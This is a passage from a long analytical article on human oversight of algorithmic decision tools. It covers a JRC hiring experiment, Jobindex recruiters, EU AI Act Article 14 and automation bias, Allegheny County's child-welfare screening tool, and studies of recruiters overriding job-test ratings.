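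Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They ranked gender last, but 51 per cent preferred men. Sixty per cent preferred Germans, and participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Those who had a tool then saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair tool that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

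### What the professionals did with the advice

The professionals did not follow either tool closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and those who had a tool earned no more than those who did not.

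| Advice | Professionals | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair tool | 474 | No gender bias found | Bias not reduced |
| Generic tool | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The gender bias that the fair tool removed was therefore against men. The generic tool reversed that bias, disadvantaging women.

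Even a tool that people follow this loosely can change a group's results if it always favours the same group. Suppose the tool grades the man higher in each of 100 pairs of one man and one woman. Professionals who follow its advice 55 times and override it 45 times select 55 men and 45 women. The impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but five fewer women are selected than in an even split.

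The professionals' own preferences, such as a preference for Germans, affected their decisions about as much with the fair tool as with the generic tool or no tool. This eased one of the researchers' worries, that a prejudiced person might use neutral grades as a baseline to discriminate more precisely.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. They also say the professionals followed the generic tool more often when its preferences matched their own. This does not necessarily mean that the professionals gave the tool's advice more weight when they agreed with it. If a person's preferences and the tool's advice each affect the choice separately, the choice will match the advice more often when the person's preferences favour the same option.

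The professionals had formal and real authority over each case, since they could reject any recommendation without asking permission, though the researchers had chosen the models and their inputs. The professionals did not have to justify their choices to anyone, and their overrides did not make them better at picking strong performers. A reviewer who checked only the fair tool, which gave no weight to nationality, would have missed the nationality bias in the final choices.

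The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In the project's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) say that overseers often go along with a tool's bias when it fits the organisation's norms and objectives. Interviews with 13 volunteers are weak evidence for that claim. But if it is true, whoever sets the company's policy has considerable influence over cases that the manager formally decides.

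The experiment's five-minute task of adding numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and a few euros are a small incentive for someone used to approving loans. The experiment also tested only one simple kind of fair tool, so the results may not apply to models that developers have adjusted to produce equal selection rates.

A more important limit may be that the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information about each applicant. In the interviews, professionals said they could judge "soft" qualities and individual circumstances better than a machine, but the experiment gave them no such details to judge. A person with no more information than the tool can override it only by weighing the same facts differently, guessing, or following a preference.

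### Why a fairer tool can leave a biased decision unchanged

The fair tool did not reduce nationality bias, even though it ignored nationality. A mathematical model in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) helps to explain why. In the model, a person holds a belief about how two groups differ, receives a prediction from a tool, and updates the belief in the statistically correct way. If the prediction contains no information about the difference between the groups, the person has no reason to revise that belief.

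In an invented example, a manager predicts how well applicants would perform on a scale from 0 to 100. The manager believes that men average 60 and women 50, but the true averages are 56 and 54. The employer has records of 20 men and 20 women whose averages happen to match the true ones. A gender-blind tool reports the overall average, 55. A gender-aware tool reports 56 for men and 54 for women.

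The manager already expected an overall average of 55, so the gender-blind tool changes nothing. Had it reported 58, the manager would have raised both predictions by the same amount, and the gap would still be 10 points. The gender-aware tool contradicts the manager's belief about each group, so both predictions move towards the records. How far they move depends on how much evidence there is and how sure the manager was:

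**final gap = (σ² × believed gap + m × τ² × true gap) ÷ (σ² + m × τ²)**

Here m is the number of records for each group, σ² measures how much individuals vary, and τ² measures how unsure the manager is about each group's average. With σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and m = 20, the final gap is (100 × 10 + 20 × 25 × 2) ÷ (100 + 20 × 25), or about 3.3 points.

| Who predicts | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
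| Manager alone | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Gender-blind tool alone | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Manager with gender-blind tool | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Gender-aware tool alone | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| Manager with gender-aware tool | 56.7 | 53.3 | 3.3 |

Once the manager makes the final prediction, the gender-aware tool leaves a much smaller gap than the gender-blind one. With 200 records for each group instead of 20, that gap would shrink to about 2.2 points. Gillis and colleagues show that, with enough data, the gender-aware tool also makes the manager's predictions more accurate. An auditor who compared only the tools would prefer the gender-blind one, because its gap is 0 rather than 2.

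This result depends on sound records and on a manager who is mistaken but willing to learn. It does not cover a manager who knows that women perform almost as well and still prefers men, or one whom no evidence can persuade. If past supervisors marked women down unfairly, a gender-aware tool would present their ratings as facts. Anti-discrimination law may also prevent an employer from using such a tool, whatever its effect on the final gap.

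Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 online participants, who guessed how well other people had done on a maths test. Each participant saw the person's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. In preliminary results, participants who saw averages for men and women combined guessed that men had done better overall, though women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for each gender, the difference between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. But even those who saw combined averages gave similar guesses for men and women of the same age and education, so their error seems to have come from misjudging how education and age related to women's scores, not from marking women down for their gender.

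The model would explain why nationality bias persisted with the fair tool in the JRC experiment, because the grades gave people no reason to change their minds about Italians or Germans. It does not explain why the gender bias disappeared. The fair tool listed gender as "irrelevant", and some professionals may have taken this as a finding about men and women, or as a hint about how to behave. But it also listed nationality as irrelevant, without the same effect. This may be partly because the professionals cared more about nationality than gender to begin with.

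### Recruiters and recommendations at a Danish job portal

Biased advice also affected people's choices in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues on hiring recommendations from language models. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite it as evidence that biased recommendations can alter and limit human decisions. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious bias. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, said the team used a laboratory experiment because real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

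Kaya and Bogers did have real data, because Kaya works at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has shown them 100 recommended candidates first. Recruiters can check these or skip them and search for themselves. They do not see candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth or gender.

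The study covered 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 and skipped the recommendations for the other 21,695. For each way of choosing candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The tool's top recommendations, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
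| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – found in later searches for the same job | 0.876 |

Recruiters and AI together produced the most gender-balanced lists. Recruiters made the tool's list more balanced, then found an even more balanced group through their own searches. Gender balance also improved at each step from the candidates they only saw in the results, to those whose CVs they only opened, to those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers take this as a sign that closer attention leads to fairer choices. They suggest that the tool may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

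The study does not show that checking the recommendations caused the improvement, because recruiters chose which jobs to check them for, and the choice was not random. It often depended on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. Recruiters may also have skipped the recommendations more often when they were busy and had less time to think about each candidate.

The tool's results suggest the jobs did differ. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list, against 0.699 for all jobs. Weighting by the number of jobs, that implies a ratio of about 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. The tool therefore produced more balanced lists for the checked jobs before any recruiter had looked at them. This difference of about 0.03 is not much smaller than the 0.041 difference between the two groups of recruiters. The calculation is rough, but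 it suggests that the recruiters' use of the tool may explain less of the difference between them. Kaya and Bogers also give the recruiters' difference as 0.063 in their text, which does not match the ratios they report.

The comparison with the whole CV database also needs care, since few people in it are qualified for any one job. But occupation does not explain everything. Within individual job categories, women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for executives and board members. Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire, so the study cannot show whether recruiters made better hires when they departed from the recommendations.

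Jobindex's recruiters had real authority over whom to contact. They ignored the recommendations for 37 per cent of jobs, and for the rest they could add anyone they found. An audit of the tool alone would have found a ratio of 0.699, well below the four-fifths threshold, but the lists recruiters produced with the tool's help were above the threshold.

Differences between the two settings could explain why human involvement appeared to help at Denmark's Jobindex but not in the JRC experiment, though neither study tested this directly. The JRC's professionals chose between two people whose gender and nationality they could see, and they had no further information to consult. Jobindex's recruiters could not see gender, but they could open full CVs and search for other candidates. They also contacted about 23 people for each job, so they could add a woman without rejecting a man.

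### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight compulsory for many such tools. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment and credit decisions. It requires the provider, the company that develops or sells a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

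- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor how it works;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene while it is running, or stop it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to a test of decision authority, because an employee who needs a superior's consent for every override would arguably lack the necessary authority.

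These duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three reasons to expect human oversight to make decisions fairer. People can correct a tool's bias. They can also answer for the result, which software cannot. And they can consider circumstances that a tool ignores, such as a bereavement that explains an employee's missed deadlines.

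The JRC and Jobindex studies give mixed evidence for the first reason. The argument about circumstances is plausible, but it applies only if the overseer has information beyond the score. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it does not make that person's decisions fair. Holding the overseer responsible can also be unfair to them, since Corrêa and colleagues call the overseer the last and weakest link in the chain.

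They criticise the Act for relying on the provider to identify oversight measures, since the provider may not know which groups an employer's decisions will affect. The employer, as deployer, knows more about this, but the Act does not expressly require the two to work together before the system goes into use. A provider could therefore supply a working override button to an employer whose staff do not know when to use it.

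The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines "effective" oversight as human involvement that improves outcomes, including by promoting fairness. Under that definition, a person with full power to overrule a tool is not an effective overseer if their overrides make outcomes less fair. Improving outcomes is a sensible goal, but an employer that finds its oversight ineffective still needs to know whether staff lacked the power to correct the tool or used it badly.

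The JRC's researchers want organisations to check final outcomes as well as the AI tools. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations set guidelines on when to override AI advice, continuously monitor AI-assisted decisions, and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. With such data, a bank could see whether a loan officer's overrides consistently favoured applicants of the officer's own nationality.

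### The difficulty of proving automation bias

Article 14 names automation bias but no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the article is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 omits algorithm aversion, the main problem the JRC's researchers reported. A provider might therefore encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations, and applicants could lose out when those recommendations were sound.

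The Act also only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, so some providers may conclude that a paragraph in the instructions is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and think providers should take measures that make the bias less likely. The JRC experiment gives some reason to doubt that a notice would work. Participants followed the generic tool as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that the generic tool might lead them to discriminate.

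The causes of automation bias are also spread across organisations. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, while an employer controls workload, training and how staff are held accountable for mistakes. If a manager accepts a bad recommendation at the end of a ten-hour shift, the provider can blame the long shift and the employer can blame the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier think employers should also have to address the causes they control, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

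Even when responsibility is clear, a claimant would struggle to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. If a manager rejects an applicant whom the tool graded poorly, the record could look the same whether the manager deferred to the grade or read the file and agreed with it. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating those conditions for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

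A standard psychological test might one day help, but none is ready yet. Psychologists still disagree about how well even the implicit association test predicts behaviour, and it measures unconscious associations rather than attention to a machine. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions in which overseers worked. An expert could check, for example, what training the overseers received or whether timestamps show that they approved files too quickly to have read them.

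It may also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women receive interviews. The ratio is 0.75, which is below the provider's target, but with so few applicants the employer might reasonably judge the process fair. A court would apply EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. If the overseer let the list stand, it would be hard to say whether this was automation bias or a defensible judgement.

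Regular tests with planted errors would give a court better evidence than any single disputed file, but an employer that expects bad results has a reason not to run them.

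## Child-welfare call screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For about a year and a half in 2016 and 2017, a software fault made some of the scores shown to staff wrong. Researchers later checked whether staff had followed the wrong scores, which made the fault similar to a test with deliberately planted errors.

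Studies of the county's records provide evidence that staff corrected the tool's errors and narrowed its racial disparities. The evidence that the tool made children better off is weaker.

### From a phone call to an investigation

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours report concerns about a child, and state staff sort the reports into two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate all of them. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, and the county may dismiss them. About 85 per cent of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) were GPS referrals.

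A call screener in Allegheny County's Department of Human Services gathers information from the caller and from county records, then recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the county investigates, a caseworker from a regional office visits the home.

Since August 2016, the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child in the household, the current version estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses birth records and records of earlier child-welfare referrals, courts, jail and other county services, but not race. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

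In September 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use. The page presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. That description is loose, because the model predicts removal from home, which depends on what investigators notice and what a judge decides as well as on what happened to the child.

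For some families, the software replaces the number with a label and fills in a default decision. Allegheny County DHS (2024) set out the rules as of April that year:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
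| Any other | The score | None |

Supervisors may override either default, and the county says they regularly do. Dismissing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors also had to document their reasons for dismissing a referral with the highest-risk flag, which the county then called a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor who dismisses such a referral therefore has a written decision to answer for if the child later comes to harm.

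Supervisors decide individual cases under rules set by the county's leadership. An earlier low-risk protocol applied only to scores below 11 in households with no child under 12. The county later raised the score limit and lowered the age limit, which made dismissal the default for more families. Investigators never see the score, so it affects their work only by changing which families they visit.

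### What staff did when the scores were wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the software fault. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen, most of which were correct or nearly so. They excluded cases in which staff had no choice, leaving 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

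Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but their selection changed. Among referrals whose correct scores called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Call screeners used their own judgement as well as the score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of the referrals whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, against 15 per cent of the rest. The investigators had not seen any score, so their decisions give some independent support to the screeners' judgement.

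The evidence that staff spotted wrong scores is weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all referrals that carried the mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They dismissed the other 43 per cent of the mistakenly flagged referrals, even though each dismissal needed a supervisor's approval. Below the highest scores, staff showed little sign of spotting overestimates.

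The fault came close to an authority test because the errors appeared in real cases, in both directions, and staff did not know that anyone would check. Unlike in the planted-error check, however, assessors had not agreed on the right decision in each case, so the researchers used the tool's own corrected score as the benchmark. A family flagged by mistake might still have needed a visit, so the 43 per cent is not a true catch rate.

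The fault also did not affect cases at random. Staff may have read a family's long history, listened to the caller and decided to investigate without noticing that the score was too low. The study therefore provides little evidence of whether they could detect a faulty tool, but it is good evidence that they had real authority, because a wrong score often did not determine the outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The professionals in the European Commission experiment had no such records, and their overrides did not improve their choices. Screeners who have always worked with a score may be less practised at reading the records.

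Some Allegheny staff felt less free to disagree with the tool than these figures suggest. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), as summarised by the county in 2024, screeners described pressure to follow the tool and reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing. They did not know how the tool weighed its data, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out. Before the tool was introduced, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, so they had little chance to improve. In 2024 the county planned to give them feedback on which overrides helped.

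*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of child-welfare workers' discussions. The workers ignored mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. They explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. That fits the Allegheny pattern, but workers can give this explanation whether an override is good or bad.

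### Staff decisions compared with the algorithm alone

Cheng and colleagues examined how racial disparities would have changed if the county had let the tool decide. They applied a hypothetical policy to past referrals, under which the county would investigate every child with a corrected score of 15 or more and dismiss everyone else. They chose 15 because the screen labelled scores of 15 and above "high risk", and because the resulting number of investigations was close to the real one. They then compared these hypothetical decisions with those staff had made between August 2016 and May 2018.

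In the original results, the algorithm alone would have investigated 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool had a gap of 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the comparison again:

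| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone, from a score of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff clearly produced a smaller gap than this hypothetical policy would have, but not a much smaller one than they had before the tool arrived. It would therefore be misleading to say that they cut disparities by more than half without stating that the comparison is with the hypothetical policy.

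The corrected data also weaken the case for a cut-off of 15. In these data, the algorithm alone would have investigated about 59 per cent of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47 per cent. Part of the difference in gaps could therefore come from the algorithm investigating more children overall. In the original data, however, staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off from 10 to 20, so the direction of the result probably does not depend on the cut-off.

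The re-run also reversed the finding that the algorithm alone was more accurate than staff. Accuracy was 51.0 per cent for the algorithm and 46.5 per cent for staff in the original analysis, but 48.4 and 50.4 per cent with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result establishes which is more accurate. A decision to investigate can itself lead to a removal, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a family under the opposite decision.

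The researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn why staff disagreed with the tool. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to dismiss the referral because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, a score of 11 suggested moderate risk, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and serious dental problems.

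Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families with long histories in public systems too high and those without them too low. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to a family's present situation. Black families have more of these records on average, so discounting the records narrows the racial gap even if the screener isn't thinking about race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners, however, said they did consider racial bias in who gets reported.

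These accounts are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff the disparity figures before asking about them, which may have encouraged explanations that fitted the figures.

### How disparities changed after adoption

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether the racial gap in investigations was smaller with the tool than when staff had screened calls on their own. Two of the three researchers belonged to the team that built the tool. They studied 79,725 General Protective Services referrals from 2010 to September 2019, counting a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child. Before the county introduced the tool, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for Black referrals than for white ones. Afterwards, the gap narrowed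 by 3.3 points. Among referrals with similar characteristics and risk scores, it narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.3.

The gap fell most among scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. Before the tool, staff had been more likely to investigate a high-scoring Black family than a white family with the same score. Making investigation the default for both reduced that difference. The gap for all referrals partly reopened in later years, but the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

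In this study the default, which limits discretion, appears to have narrowed disparities, while Cheng and colleagues credit staff with narrowing them by departing from the tool. Both can be right, because following every score would widen the overall gap, since Black children receive high scores more often, but a default can still make staff treat families with the same high score more alike. An audit limited to families with equal scores would not detect the disparity in the scores themselves.

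The comparison over time assumes that, without the tool, the gap would have stayed on its earlier path. To check this for removals from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues used CPS referrals as a control group, because the county investigates them all whatever the tool predicts. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about 48 per cent. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

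A county-commissioned evaluation by Stanford researchers covers a later period, October 2019 to March 2021. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the racial gap shrank by 32 per cent for investigations, 92 per cent for opened cases and 100 per cent for removals. Only the figure for opened cases was statistically significant. The period includes the first year of the pandemic, when schools and clinics saw fewer children. The county also made other policy changes alongside the tool.

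### Objections to the tool's inputs and purpose

Critics object that the tool treats contact with public agencies as a sign of danger. A parent with private insurance can see a therapist without creating a county record, while a poorer parent with the same illness may create dozens. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the argument that families already under heavy surveillance face arbitrary decisions, which then become data for tools like Allegheny's. Because the model is trained on past removals, it may predict which families agencies and courts tended to separate rather than which children were in danger.

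The county stopped using public-assistance records as an input in November 2018. It had also reported that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. But one supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that other records, such as public mental-health treatment, could still raise the scores of families on welfare. The gap in scores shows that leaving out race does not solve this problem either.

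Another dispute is over whether the tool discriminates against disabled people. The campaign group Project Milk Carton says a federal inquiry into this has been open since 2022 without public findings (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026, *The Number That Knocks*). An open inquiry does not show that the tool discriminates against disabled people, but the racial comparisons cannot rule that out.

The county's 2024 summary describes discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and administrators criticised predictive tools. The county replied that many of their concerns did not appear justified, and cited the evidence of smaller racial gaps. But participants also wanted the money to go to families, and affected families to help decide how agencies use such tools. Smaller racial gaps do not answer either request, because both concern authority over the rule rather than bias.

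### Whether children were better off

Even if staff correct wrong scores and the racial gap narrows, children may not be any safer. The gap would also narrow if staff investigated fewer cases involving Black children who needed help.

Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for such harm by counting referrals that the county had dismissed but where the child was removed within six months. These fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 referrals for white children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children. Investigations that found no substantiated allegation fell by 18 per cent for both groups. The county apparently missed fewer serious cases while carrying out fewer unnecessary investigations, which is encouraging. But removals and substantiated allegations are decisions by officials, not direct measures of children's safety, and there was no control group for the missed cases.

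The Stanford evaluation found that repeat reports fell after the tool was introduced but rose among CPS families. Removals after an investigation also fell. These results do not separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in the period, and the fall in removals could mean that children were safer or that the county failed to protect some of them.

The more direct evidence comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether staff could see a similar score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. But the Colorado tool set no default decisions, and only 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency there were Black, so the result may not apply to Allegheny. In 2024, Allegheny County DHS still listed evaluating the effect on child safety as a future task.

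## Managers' exceptions to job-test recommendations

Call screeners in Allegheny County could read a family's records, and many of their overrides seem to have corrected the tool. A recruiter who hires against a job test's recommendation may also know something the test missed, but she may be mistaken or simply like the applicant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compared these explanations using records from 15 companies and found that recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

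### The test and its effect on job tenure

All the companies were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Employees worked alone, mostly on a single task. The companies paid for several weeks of training, but the median employee stayed only 99 days.

An outside supplier sold the companies an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and likely behaviour at work. The supplier's algorithm, built on the answers and later performance of earlier applicants, rated about 48 per cent of new applicants green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow (moderate) and 20 per cent red (lowest). The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

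The records cover nearly 266,000 hires, two-thirds of them from before the test. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. After adjusting for local unemployment, hiring date and other factors, they found that the test lengthened tenure by about 25 per cent and raised the chance that a new employee would stay a year by 7.5 percentage points.

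Recruiters at every location kept their discretion throughout, so these gains compare recruiters who had the test with recruiters who did not.

### How the researchers counted exceptions

A recruiter made an exception if she hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. A simple count would be unfair to recruiters who had few green applicants to choose from. The researchers therefore divided each count by the highest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of jobs:

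**exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible**

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens miss out, so hiring the yellow applicant counts as three exceptions. She could have made as many as 19 by hiring both reds and one yellow. Her exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or about 16 per cent.

The exception rate averaged 22 per cent across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants and 445 recruiters. Exceptions were common enough to suggest that recruiters had real authority over individual cases, although the researchers did not observe that authority directly. At one company, for example, recruiters typically recommended an applicant to another manager, who made the final decision.

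### What exceptions suggest about recruiters' judgement

Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that a recruiter who wants the best employee and judges her own knowledge correctly will depart from the test's recommendation only when she has good reason, so her exceptions should improve her hires. A recruiter who favours people like herself, or trusts her instincts too much, will also make exceptions, but hers will lead to worse hires. If recruiters who make more exceptions get worse results, better information cannot be the only reason for the exceptions.

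Among recruiters at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened tenure by an estimated 9 per cent or so at locations with exception rates one standard deviation above average, and by about 45 per cent at those one standard deviation below. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but it conflicts with these estimates.

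Hoffman and colleagues tested whether some recruiters were right to pass over green applicants because those applicants were unusually weak. They compared higher-rated applicants who were passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated applicants chosen first. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14 and 12 per cent longer than the red, respectively.

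The data also do not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned down an offer would appear to have made an exception. The result still held among groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

This is fairly good evidence that recruiters made too many exceptions, but not that every exception was wrong. The study also cannot separate prejudice from honest error, because both would lead to worse hires. The difference matters to an employer choosing a remedy, because feedback on past hires may help an overconfident recruiter but will do little for one who knows the results and still prefers candidates who share her hobby.

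### What tenure leaves out

How long employees stay may not reflect how well they work. The researchers also had data on output per hour for 62,427 employees at six of the companies. They found no sign that recruiters were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive people. They also found no clear evidence that recruiters who made more exceptions hired less productive people. Output per hour counts finished tasks, so it could miss qualities such as patience with an upset customer.

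The study did not compare exceptions by applicants' race, sex or age, so it does not show whether recruiters or the test treated groups unfairly. A test that predicts long tenure could give lower scores to people who had left earlier jobs to care for relatives. A recruiter who hired them anyway might reduce a disparity between women and men while lowering her hires' average tenure. An employer that judged her by tenure alone would miss the reduced disparity.

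Recruiters often had targets or incentives, according to a manager at the test supplier. But they generally did not supervise the people they hired, so if a new employee quit after a month, somebody else had to cover the work. Managers who will work with an applicant may learn more from their hiring mistakes and know more about what a complex job requires. Hoffman and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to such jobs.

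### How the threat of being overruled reduces effort

The results seem to favour taking discretion away from recruiters, but recruiters may then stop looking for information the test lacks. Aghion and Tirole model this problem mathematically. In a hiring version of their model, a superior and a subordinate can each spend time finding out which applicant would be best, and they may prefer different applicants.

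If the superior has formal authority and learns enough to choose, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned enough, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. His work therefore affects the outcome only when she is uninformed. If he has formal authority, his work affects the outcome whether or not she is informed. The benefit he expects from extra effort is:

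**if the superior can overrule him: (1 − E) × b**

**if he has the final say: (1 − β × E) × b**

E is the probability that the superior learns enough to choose, b is what the subordinate gains if his favourite option is chosen, and β is the share of that gain he would get from the superior's favourite. If E is 0.5 and β is 0.4, extra effort is worth 0.5b to him when she can overrule him and 0.8b when she can't, so he investigates more when the decision is his.

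A subordinate can thus find out very little when his superior is well informed. Aghion and Tirole argue that keeping a superior somewhat overloaded can help an organisation, because she interferes less and her subordinates take more initiative. They also show that when a superior and subordinate want very different things, the subordinate may withhold information that would help her overrule him.

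Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model, in which supervision can reduce effort, from cases where everyone already knows what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases, more checking improves behaviour. A recruiter's job involves both situations, since she must not discriminate and must also find out who would do the job well. Her employer can check for discrimination without second-guessing every choice she makes.

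### Why a company might prefer a person to a better-aligned AI

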